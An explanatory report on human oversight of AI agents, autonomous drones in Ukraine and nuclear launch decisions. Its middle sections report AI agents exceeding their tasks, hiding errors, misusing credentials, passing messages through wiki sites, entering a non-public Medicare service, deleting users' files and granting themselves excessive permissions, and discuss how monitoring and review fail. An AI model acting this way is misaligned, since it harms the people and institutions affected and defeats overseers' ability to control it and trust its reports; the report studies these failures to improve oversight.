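An agent may depart from its plan when it runs into an error, but research has found that experienced developers tend to treat the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do. Someone therefore has to check the result too, which can be harder than expected.

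### A correct answer from the wrong method

In July 2026, the American research institute Data & Society published *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study of this problem by Passi and Singh. It reports their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where researchers were testing how well agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, performed ordinary scientific tasks.

In one task, the agent had to use video data to compare the speed of fruit flies with a small light on and off. The laboratory's normal method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent's figures were within the permitted error, so the researchers first believed it had succeeded. When they reviewed its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group.

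If five flies move at 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 millimetres per second, for example, their average speed is 12. An agent that looks only at the fifth fly overestimates the average by a third, although looking only at the third would give the right answer. No command in the laboratory's analysis was dangerous, so there would have been no reason to stop the analysis at a permission request or an automatic check.

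Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right legs, which should alternate as a fly walks, so that he could check a long chain of calculations at a glance. If the legs did not alternate, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the plot could still look right when every label was off by one video frame, which can happen because some programming languages count from zero and others from one.

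Reading everything the agents did is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper.

The laboratory also had trouble deciding how much to tell an agent beforehand. A short instruction left the agent to make its own assumptions, while a detailed one nearly gave it the solution and required a scientist to anticipate every important choice. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short instruction, but the detailed one cost more to run.

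Passi and Singh conclude that overseers must understand the system, see what it is doing and be able to control it in order to intervene in time. Sterz and colleagues give a similar account, but Passi and Singh place more of the duty on companies. They say companies that build agents should let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. Companies that deploy agents should give reviewers time, training and authority, and should arrange access to the agent's records before anything goes wrong.

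The fieldwork shows in detail how competent people miss mistakes, but it does not measure how often they do. The researchers were also looking for failures and had more time to find them than most users would.

### When overseeing wears down the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's argument about fading skills to AI agents, saying that the more people use an agent, the harder they find it to judge its work and the more they rely on it. The decline among the Polish colonoscopy doctors may be an example from another field.

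Mitchell and colleagues add that reviewers' fatigue may also affect how later agents behave. Developers often treat approval as a sign that a system did well, and may train later versions on it. Tired reviewers are more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If training rewards such summaries, later agents may produce more of them, making careful review even less likely.

Mitchell and colleagues' position paper relies mostly on research into other kinds of automation and on programmers' accounts of their own experience. Nobody has yet measured the training effect as a whole. One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions while the user tries to keep up, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn their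 weaknesses. This gives reason to expect trouble for now, but it doesn't show that people will never learn.

They want companies to design oversight around the limits of human attention:

- The agent finishes a meaningful unit of work and presents it all at once for review.
- Reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- Employers plant known errors in the agent's work, and offer a break or retraining to reviewers who miss them.
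- Staff take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do some work without AI.
- Reviewers do not benefit personally from approving the work, and have no output targets that punish careful reading.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike products that make them think harder.

Anthropic moved most of the reviewing from people to an automatic check. Its study suggests that breaks and rotation alone would not be enough, because testers missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Reviewing larger units of work might help more, since it changes what people look at. Mitchell and colleagues did not test this, so there is no direct comparison between redesigned human review and the automatic check.

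Checking commands with software also has drawbacks. A blind spot in the check affects every customer at once, and someone still has to test the check after each update. Its only evidence of what the user wants is what the user has written. And if people stop reviewing commands altogether, they may get worse at it, which would matter when the check hands a difficult session back to them.

The two approaches conflict less than they seem to. Mitchell and colleagues propose automatic checks, among other remedies, to save human attention for decisions that need judgment. Software can examine every command, while people set the limits, read the plan and inspect the result. An employer could also plant errors, as they suggest, to repeat Anthropic's experiment on its own staff, with its own code at stake.

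### Limits that work without anyone watching

Other safeguards reduce the damage from a bad command that nobody notices. The simplest is to give the agent only the permissions it needs. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The automatic check caught the mistake, but if the agent's own account had been unable to grant such a role, the command would have failed even without the check.

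A sandbox is an isolated copy of the project where the agent can work without reaching the rest of the computer or the internet. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but laborious, because someone must configure each new capability and many tasks need a network connection. This is presumably one reason people turn them off.

Programmers can also make actions reversible. Version control software stores earlier versions of a project and shows which lines have changed, so a user can usually undo a bad edit. Tests catch some errors before anyone accepts the result. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) points out that tests cover only part of what a program should do, and that an agent that writes its own tests may build its mistaken assumptions into them.

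The value of these measures became clear in July 2026, when an investor reported that Codex had deleted most of the files in his home folder during a clean-up task (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1671*). OpenAI investigated a handful of reports of deleted files, and the company's Thibault Sottiaux called the deletions an honest mistake by the model (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most happened when users gave the model full access with both the sandbox and the automatic review turned off.

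A rough formula shows how the safeguards combine:

lasting harm = dangerous commands × share missed × share that cannot be undone

Suppose a firm's agents issue 20,000 commands a day, two of them dangerous. An automatic check that misses 11 per cent of dangerous commands lets one through about every four and a half working days. If backups and version control can undo nine in ten of these, lasting harm occurs about once in nine weeks. With the same backups but human approval that misses 86 per cent, it occurs about every six working days. In this example, making nine in ten actions reversible reduces lasting harm tenfold, replacing the human with the automatic check reduces it about eightfold, and doing both reduces it nearly eightyfold.

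Zhu and Cai propose "justified delegation", a general rule that an organisation should let an agent do more only when it has evidence that it can limit the agent's authority, detect its failures and recover from them. This is a form of staged oversight, but it depends on more than the agent's past record. For example, an agent with a perfect record in a sandbox may still not be ready to work on a database that has no backup.

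### OpenAI's incidents of 2026

Agents do not always stay within the systems their owners intended. In September 2026 OpenAI admitted that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards and said more openness about such incidents was needed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Later that month the company began publishing reports under a new disclosure framework, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). The first six reports concerned unreleased models in training and evaluation. The incidents included hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*.

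Four more followed in October. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

The best-known incident involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service. It opened files and wrote others to an internal server but did not reach personal Medicare information, according to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia*.

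OpenAI found the breach about eight weeks later, in mid-August, while reviewing old training and evaluation activity. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a public inbox. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which compiles the timeline from press reports and OpenAI's account, adds that the agency took another five days to inform Australia's cyber security authority. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the prime minister criticised OpenAI's response. OpenAI has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

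Permission requests help little here, because training and evaluation usually involve no customer who could answer them. Restricted access and faster monitoring would have helped more. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the evaluation organisation METR, also covers other companies' agents. In 25 cases, an agent knowingly exceeded its task and took steps to conceal something, and five of these could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. But none of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. That conclusion holds only if the monitoring stays intact and somebody reads the results within hours instead of months.

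### Stopping an agent and undoing its actions

The EU's AI Act requires that the overseer of a high-risk system be able to reverse its output and stop it in a safe state. In *Regulating AI Agents*, the legal scholars Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) consider it naive to assume that this is possible with agents. An emergency shutdown triggered by certain events works only if someone can specify those events in advance, and agents often face situations that nobody foresaw. Undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist if the agent has sent a payment or published a secret.

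Their argument is strongest for agents that act on the outside world. A coding agent in an isolated workspace does have a safe earlier state, because version control has stored it. A person can also stop an agent without a predefined trigger if they notice the problem in time. But stopping halfway may itself cause trouble, for instance if the agent has moved only half of a customer database to a new server.

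Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but many are not high-risk, so the duty of oversight does not cover them. Where the duty does apply, Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the law requires providers to design oversight measures but does not clearly require deployers to carry them out. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, so a court might still read the law as requiring them to carry out those measures.

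Gardhouse and colleagues also describe a "many-hands problem". One company trains the model, another builds the agent, a third uses it and others supply its tools, and none of them sees the whole risk. Toolmakers often fall outside the Act's main categories. Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to pay more attention to agents' tools and permissions, and to monitor how agents behave after release instead of relying on occasional reports.

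People outside this chain have even less control. Services Australia, the agency that received OpenAI's email, had not chosen to use the agent and had no button to stop it. It could only secure its own server, and it learned of the breach when OpenAI decided to report it.

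## Armed drones in Ukraine and the talks on autonomous weapons

The pilot of an armed drone can normally call off an attack until the last second, but only over a radio link that the enemy is trying to jam. Russian and Ukrainian engineers have responded by letting drones fly the last stretch to the target by themselves, and both armies are now testing drones that also choose their targets.

### Jamming and the last mile

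Many of the small attack drones at the front are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which send live video to a pilot who steers by sending commands back. A jammer broadcasts strong radio noise on the same frequencies and drowns out one signal or both. Schwennesen reports in *Eyewitness to war* that drone makers have partly protected the commands by making the radio hop between frequencies, but that the video remains a weak point. A pilot who loses the video cannot aim, even if the drone still receives commands.

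*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research organisation CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with drone makers and Ukrainian officials. It describes portable Russian jammers that protect a circle of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, and larger ones that cover much wider areas. Hills and buildings also block the signal between operator and drone. Even a working link can lag by two to three seconds, during which a truck at 50 km/h moves roughly 30 to 40 metres.

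The usual remedy is last-mile guidance, in which software steers the drone during its final approach. With the VGI-9, a widely used system, an attack goes like this:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area. If jamming begins on the way, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone is through.
2. The pilot searches the video for a target and confirms it.
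3. The pilot activates the lock-on, and the software follows the target and steers towards it.
4. If the link survives, the pilot can still make small corrections. If it fails, the drone attacks anyway.

If the drone flies at 100 km/h and locks on from one kilometre, the average range CSIS gives for recognising targets in combat, it reaches the target in 36 seconds. It spends about nine of those seconds inside a jammer's 250-metre circle. Without the lock-on, jamming during that time could make the attack fail.

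CSIS reports that autonomous guidance raises the success rate from about 10 to 20 per cent to about 70 to 80 per cent. The average number of drones needed for one hit is

1 ÷ chance of a hit

which is about eight at 12 per cent and between one and two at 75 per cent. This agrees with CSIS's estimate that one or two drones can now do the work of eight or nine. The figures come from people who build or use the drones, and no controlled trial supports them, but a guidance module costs only $50 to $100, so even a much smaller gain would pay for it. The war newsletter Trench Art describes such guidance as widespread.

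Ukrainian units also counter jamming without autonomy, by steering drones through fibre-optic cables (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, 2026, *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*). Radio noise does not affect a cable, so the pilot keeps control until impact, but the drone can fly only as far as the cable reaches.

### Locking on and choosing

With last-mile guidance, a person chooses a specific target, such as a truck, less than a minute before the drone hits it. If the link then fails, the person can't intervene in the remaining seconds, much as with a guided missile that nobody can recall. A civilian might walk up to the truck in that time, but software has not determined what counts as a target.

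When a drone searches an area, however, people choose a place, a time and a kind of target, and the software picks the object to attack, so the software has to tell a tank from a tractor. CSIS found in early 2025 that Ukrainian forces still left decisions to attack to people, and in March 2026 KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* still described military AI as mainly human-in-the-loop.

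Going from lock-on to automatic targeting is a small technical step. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law told CSIS that it planned to add automatic bomb release and automatic targeting to its lock-on module. The pilot would then only have to launch the drone and mark a point on a map.

Jamming alone is a weak reason to build drones that find their own targets, because lock-on already restores much of the capability that jamming removes. Ukraine's shortage of people is a stronger reason. Russia has far more soldiers, drone pilots have become prime targets, and a drone that finds its own targets does not occupy a pilot for the whole flight.

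### What is known about the deaths

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that two years earlier Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut in a "Terminator mode", set to destroy whatever they found. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says the test reportedly killed two Russian soldiers and calls it a one-off.

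The only source for the claim is a man in the drone business. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that Kyiv has not confirmed it and officially fields no weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. CSIS, writing after the supposed test, found no full autonomy on the battlefield and only small experiments with swarms, in which drones coordinate with one another. This does not rule out a single secret trial. But the ten drones may well have searched for targets separately, although news reports called them a swarm.

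A later case is better documented. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. According to Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, the drone's operators had programmed it to fly to the station and pick its exact target there, most likely propane tanks, but it hit a wall on the way in.

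Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises why Ukrainian investigators think no pilot was involved. The drone had a camera but no antenna, and none of the roughly six drones in its group was sending radio signals. The contents of its small Nvidia computer were not encrypted, so the investigators could see the terrain images the drone used to navigate and the kinds of object it was trained to attack. Reporters photographed the same type of computer in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the identification. The rest of the evidence comes from officials of Ukraine, a party to the war, but it is far more detailed than Kokhanovskyy's account.

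Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, called this the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) had recorded an earlier claim about attacks on groups of people, including at markets, but an AI wrote that summary, and it is weaker evidence.

The Zaporizhzhia case shows that Russia is testing these drones over a city, but not that a pilot would have spared the three victims. People had already decided to attack a petrol station in a built-up area, and piloted Russian drones have killed many civilians too. The drone probably did not select the victims, since it seems to have crashed into a wall before it reached its target. A pilot might have avoided the wall, or might have seen people nearby and chosen to turn away.

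Ukraine is conducting its own tests in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. Nobody has reported deaths from them.

### Competition as a game

Small Wars Journal warns that once one state makes such attacks normal, others will feel compelled to follow. A simple game shows why this could happen even if nobody wants it. Suppose armies A and B each decide whether to keep a human choosing every target. Each outcome has a score for A and then for B, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

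| | B keeps the human | B lets drones choose |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the human | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A lets drones choose | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the human, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by letting its drones choose. If B lets its drones choose, A gets 1 by keeping the human and 2 by letting its own drones choose. Whatever B does, A does better by letting its drones choose, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both therefore end up with 2, although they would each have got 3 if both had kept the human. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

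The result depends on the numbers, and there are several situations in which they mislead.

**Autonomy may be unreliable.** Drones that choose their own targets may hit friendly troops or strike decoys. If such errors lower the army's payoff by *c*, letting drones choose brings 4 − *c* against a restrained enemy and 2 − *c* against an unrestrained one. Keeping a human in control of targeting still brings 3 and 1. If *c* is greater than 1, restraint is better in both cases, even without a treaty. American commanders acted on such a calculation in 2003, when they put Patriot launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado. But *c* includes only harm that the army cares about, which may exclude civilian deaths on the other side, and it shrinks as the technology improves.

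**Others may be able to verify restraint.** Suppose the two sides have an agreement, and a violation is detected with probability *q* and then brings a penalty *P*. Breaking the agreement is worth 4 − *qP* on average, so restraint is better if *qP* is greater than 1. A penalty of 2 is enough if more than half of violations are detected. If only one in a hundred is detected, the penalty has to exceed 100, far more than any payoff in the table.

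**The game may repeat.** Each side could keep its human as long as the other does, and drop the human for good after a violation. A violator then gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. If *d* is the chance that another round follows, restraint pays when

3 ÷ (1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + 2*d* ÷ (1 − *d*), so *d* ≥ ½

This assumes that the other side notices at once. If the other side takes *k* rounds to notice, the condition becomes *d*^*k* ≥ ½. Ukraine's reported test became public after about two years. With one round a month, *k* is 24 and *d* has to be at least 0.97, so both sides must be almost certain each month that the contest will continue. Russian commanders may have learned of the test much sooner.

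The table also assumes that both sides prefer mutual restraint, but Ukraine may not. CSIS calls replacing soldiers with machines an "existential necessity" for an outnumbered army, and such an army might prefer a war in which both sides have autonomous drones to one in which neither does. In that case Ukraine would not want a treaty, and there would be no dilemma for one to solve.

Better technology that keeps a human in charge can also weaken the temptation. If lock-on and fibre-optic cables already produce most of the hits, an army gains less by giving its drones more autonomy, and the 4 in the table may fall below 3. Negotiators might therefore find it easier to defend a rule that lets drones lock on to targets but not choose them than a ban on all autonomous flight, which would deprive an army of most of its successful strikes.

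### Wood's thermostat

Even if competition removes the person from the final choice, people may still have some control over the weapon. Wood (2026), who works on the ethics of autonomous weapons at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that a weapon nobody can stop after launch can remain under meaningful human control.

Wood's example is an office thermostat set to 72°F (22°C). It heats and cools on its own, yet the person who set it is plainly in control of the temperature. Wood then imagines a smarter version that learns how warm its owner feels. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat lowers the heating, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition may fall ill. The thermostat cannot respond to the moral reason for keeping the room warm. Wood says that the thermostat was still under the owner's control and that the owner was at fault for forgetting the colleague.

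Wood uses the example to reply to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, whose tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons. Wood objects that international law does not require this of any weapon. A grenade cannot respond to moral reasons, so the soldier who throws it has to consider beforehand who may be in the building.

People can exercise the same kind of control over an autonomous weapon by limiting where, when and what it attacks. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to identify targets. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night when farmers are at home. The commander can also require several sensors to agree before it attacks, or program it never to strike anything with certain markings.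 Wood thinks people need to be in what Sean Welsh calls the "policy loop", where they set the rules, but not in the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out.

Wood also distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which a person offloads it. The anti-tank weapon extends the will of a commander who has decided to destroy the tanks in one map square and understands how the weapon will do it. An analyst who simply approves the targets that software recommends is in the loop, but has offloaded the judgment that mattered. The benefits clerk with five minutes per case and the programmers who approved dangerous commands were in much the same position.

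The distinction seems to describe how people use a system more than what kind of system it is. Wood accepts that a careful analyst can use recommendations to check their own decision. A commander who launches ten drones at an area without finding out who is in it has offloaded much of the decision.

Wood calls a demand for human control over every individual attack a "ban in disguise", because it would also rule out automatic defences against missiles. But the group Article 36, which he criticises, had already accepted that a commander can judge the effects of a sensor-fused weapon if it operates in a small area for a short time, so their disagreement is about how much a commander can know in advance.

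### Replies to Wood

Surroundings change after launch, and the commander cannot call the weapon back. The risk depends on how tight the limits are. Suppose that vehicles the weapon could mistake for tanks enter its search area at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that at least one enters during a search of *t* hours is

1 − e^(−*t*/10)

or 1.7 per cent for a ten-minute search and 45 per cent for six hours. If the area is ten times as large and has ten times the traffic, even a ten-minute search has a 15 per cent chance. Limits on place and time therefore do a great deal of work when they are strict and very little when they are loose. Landmines are the extreme case. Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026) quotes an expert who counts an anti-personnel mine as an autonomous weapon because it explodes when someone steps on it. The mine stays in one place, but it has no limit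 on time and cannot tell a soldier from a child.

Wood excludes weapons that continue to learn in the field, since nobody could know their limits. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that machine learning makes weapons unpredictable more generally, because they respond to countless features of their surroundings and may find ways to a goal that their designers did not foresee. Even software that stops learning before launch can misjudge a scene unlike any in its training. Wood would answer that the user still controls such a weapon but may be breaking the law by using it, if its effects can't be limited to military targets. The dispute is therefore partly about words, since both sides would oppose launching such a weapon.

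His account also requires competent users who know what the weapon gets wrong, which is hard to achieve in Ukraine. Developers frequently retrain their recognition software as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys, so knowledge of its weaknesses soon goes out of date. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous functions in between 30 minutes and a day. That may be long enough to learn the controls, but it is hardly long enough to learn what the software misidentifies, such as which tractors it mistakes for tanks.

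Finally, Wood assumes that states and armies act in good faith and try to obey the law. Otherwise, he says, no rules would matter and there would be no reason to discuss control. But rules can also restrain people who would like to break them, if someone can detect and punish violations, which is why the game includes the penalty *P*.

Zaporizhzhia is a hard case for Wood. Ukrainian air defence officials say that Russia has deliberately aimed these drones at civilian objects such as petrol pumps. If so, the operators limited the place and the kind of target, as Wood recommends, and used that control to commit a crime. Wood can reply that this makes it clearer who is responsible. Castellanos-Jankiewicz sees a gap in responsibility, because the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", and international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack.

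Wood is more convincing about the petrol station, since people chose it and sent a bomb there. The gap is more worrying when a weapon sent to search several kilometres for soldiers kills a farmer instead. Nobody chose the farmer or the farm, and if the drone was out of contact, there may be no video from its camera. A commander could plausibly deny having foreseen the death, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove otherwise.

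### The Pentagon's rule and the treaty proposals

In 2023, the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09, its 2012 policy on autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal reports that the revision refined the definitions and strengthened testing and review, but kept the main requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels" of human judgment over the use of force. According to the details Wood quotes, a weapon must be readily understandable to trained operators, show its status clearly, and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

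A jammed drone cannot report its status or receive an order to switch off, so these requirements can help only before launch or while the link works. A Small Wars Journal article notes that the appropriate level of human judgment is especially unclear under jamming, and argues that the Pentagon should specify when humans may leave the loop.

The 2012 version's waiver for urgent military need was a larger gap. An army that is short of pilots and under constant jamming has an urgent need every day, so such a waiver removes the restraint when competitive pressure is strongest.

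The advocacy group Human Rights Watch wants binding international law instead. In a 2016 report that Wood quotes, it said humans should control "individual attacks, not simply overall operations", and that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons could guarantee this. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published shortly before the Geneva conference, it warned that failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed. The International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz.

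The three positions would treat Wood's anti-tank weapon, used at night in a small area, differently. The directive could permit it if the commander understood its limits. Human Rights Watch's 2016 standard would forbid it because nobody controls the individual attack. Under a ban on only unpredictable weapons, its legality would depend on test results, but as Cummings noted, nobody yet knew how to certify machine-learning software. A drone that locks on to a truck a pilot has just chosen would probably satisfy all three.

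The directive's practical advantages are that it already exists and that the Pentagon can enforce it on its own forces. But it binds no other country, and the Pentagon can rewrite it if it falls behind its rivals. A treaty could change the incentives for both sides if both joined.

### Geneva, 21 November 2026

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons, met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. More than 100 states had been pushing for a new law. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a binding treaty negotiated within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

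Diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). After a session that lasted until almost five in the morning on 21 November, the conference asked states only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations.

Bot Mutiny's summary attributes this to Russian objections, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names the United States as well. Bot Mutiny had reported before the conference that both countries were trying to block binding rules. The states did agree to keep working on a text, so some newspapers overstated the outcome when they called it a collapse. But the convention works by consensus, so any state that blocked binding rules in November can block them again when the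 text is ready.

The states that want a treaty could negotiate one among themselves. It would bind them and might discourage others, but it would not change the choices facing Russia and Ukraine unless both joined.

The experts' latest draft covers human control before and during use. Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that once a drone has lost contact, only the part about control before launch can apply, and that the draft gives no responsibility to the companies that build these systems.

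### Why verification is hard

A ban on drones that choose their own targets would be harder to verify than a limit on missile silos, which inspectors can count. Such a drone may differ only in its software from one that locks on to a target a person has chosen. Both need a camera and a small computer, and an army could install the banned software the day after an inspection. Controls on parts would also be difficult, because the Nvidia computers found in Zaporizhzhia cost a few hundred dollars and are sold to students.

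The number of weapons also makes inspection harder. Ukraine is on course to produce five to six million drones and other robotic systems in 2026, according to Horowitz and colleagues. Inspecting 1 per cent would mean examining 50,000 to 60,000 machines, in workshops that Ukraine has scattered to protect them from Russian strikes.

Investigators can sometimes work out afterwards what happened. In Zaporizhzhia, the missing antenna made them suspicious, and they were lucky that the computer was unencrypted, so they could read the code. CSIS reports that Ukrainian firms encrypt their software to stop Russia from copying it, and Russian developers have the same reason to encrypt theirs. Without the code, a missing antenna proves little, because older drones that fly to fixed coordinates may not need one and drones on a fibre-optic cable do not. Finding an antenna does not prove that anyone was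 using it either.

Some rules would be easier to check than others. Investigators can tell from a crater and a list of casualties whether a weapon struck in a city or killed people instead of destroying vehicles, but they can rarely tell how much judgment a commander exercised before launch. A treaty that limits where such weapons may operate and what they may attack would therefore be more likely to produce a high *q* than one that requires only "appropriate" or "meaningful" control.

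## Nuclear launch: a decision kept in human hands

Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that competition doesn't always remove humans from decisions. The United States and Russia have competed for decades over the speed, number and accuracy of their missiles, yet there is no good evidence that either has ever let a machine launch them on its own. Both governments say publicly that people will continue to decide whether to launch. But those people may have only minutes to decide, and they depend on computers for information about what is happening.

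### From detection to impact

Some nuclear missiles stand in fixed silos, and the enemy knows where they are. Under a policy of launching on warning, a leader can fire them after sensors report an attack and before the enemy's warheads destroy them. The United States keeps this option, which it calls launch under attack. Advisers can counsel the president, but the authority to order a launch lies with the president, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). No second person has to agree, and nobody can call the missiles back, as Lewis explains in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*

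Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, set out what would happen after Russia fired a missile at the United States.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the missile's exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that it threatens North America |
| 4 to 9 | Officers notify the president and connect any advisers they can reach |
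| 9 to 10 | The head of US Strategic Command explains the threat and the possible responses |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates, while ground radars confirm the attack (by minute 15) |
| 17 to 20 | The president gives the order and proves their identity, and the Pentagon transmits it |
| 20 to 22 | Missile crews authenticate the order and unlock the missiles |
| 22 to 27 | The missiles leave their silos |
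| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

The first ten minutes go on detection, assessment and briefing, and the last ten on carrying out the order. That leaves the president

27 − 10 − 10 = 7 minutes

If the radars confirm the attack only at minute 15, just two of the seven minutes remain. Lewis also estimates that there are two to three minutes at best to weigh the options. Both estimates come from outsiders and assume that the warning and communications systems work. Blair notes that even in exercises, senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time.

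A missile from a submarine near the American coast would arrive sooner. If its flight took 15 minutes and every other step took as long as before, those steps alone would take five minutes longer than the flight, leaving the president no time to decide.

### What Petrov knew

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm sounded in a bunker outside Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty. A computer reported that a Soviet satellite had detected an American missile launch, and a few minutes later it reported four more. Tensions were already high because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three and a half weeks earlier, killing 269 people, according to RFE/RL.

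*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reconstructs what Petrov did. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. They could also look at the satellite's picture, which did not confirm a launch. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

He had reasons that the computer could not take into account. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, and he knew that the satellite system, then only nine months in service, was unreliable. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, his main reason was that he expected the United States to start a nuclear war with a barrage of missiles, not just five. An investigation reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

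Petrov, whom popular accounts credit with preventing a nuclear war, could neither launch missiles nor stop the alarm, which had apparently already gone automatically to the General Staff. He could only tell his superiors what he thought of it. If they had believed the alarm, the most they could have done was ask the country's leaders for a "preliminary command", which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order but does not itself launch missiles. Soviet procedure was then to wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig therefore considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated" and thinks others would probably have recognised the false alarm without Petrov.

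Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) contrasts Petrov, who could pause and question the machine, with people who oversee systems that act in milliseconds. The contrast is fair, but the article says he had 30 minutes to decide, which seems to confuse his decision time with a missile's flight time.

### An exercise that looked like war

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, falsely showed a massive Soviet missile strike. Data from a training scenario had entered the live warning system. Fighter jets and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked with the satellite and radar operators, who had detected no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes.

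Petrov's main argument would have failed here, because the display showed the kind of barrage he expected in a real attack. A second source of information helped because the error had not affected it.

Podvig describes a similar Soviet mistake from January 1978. The commander of a radar station was showing it to a visiting party official and ran the computer in training mode without telling his superiors. A false alarm about a Chinese attack reached the General Staff, and the army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due. Earlier, in the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about 30 Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Staff at all but one recognised it as an error.

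People did well in these cases, but the Soviet record is fragmentary, and a handful of alarms is too few to estimate how often people would fail. Much of their success also came from procedures that did not require them to act immediately.

### Perimeter

Waiting for explosions is risky if the first ones kill everyone who can order a response. The Soviet Union's answer was Perimeter, a backup system that uses special rockets to transmit the launch order directly to missile silos, bypassing the normal chain of command. According to Podvig, it could act only after several conditions had been met:

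1. The national leadership has sent the preliminary command, which authorises a reserve command post to act.
2. The post has confirmed nuclear explosions.
3. It has established that the leadership and the General Staff's command centre are lost.

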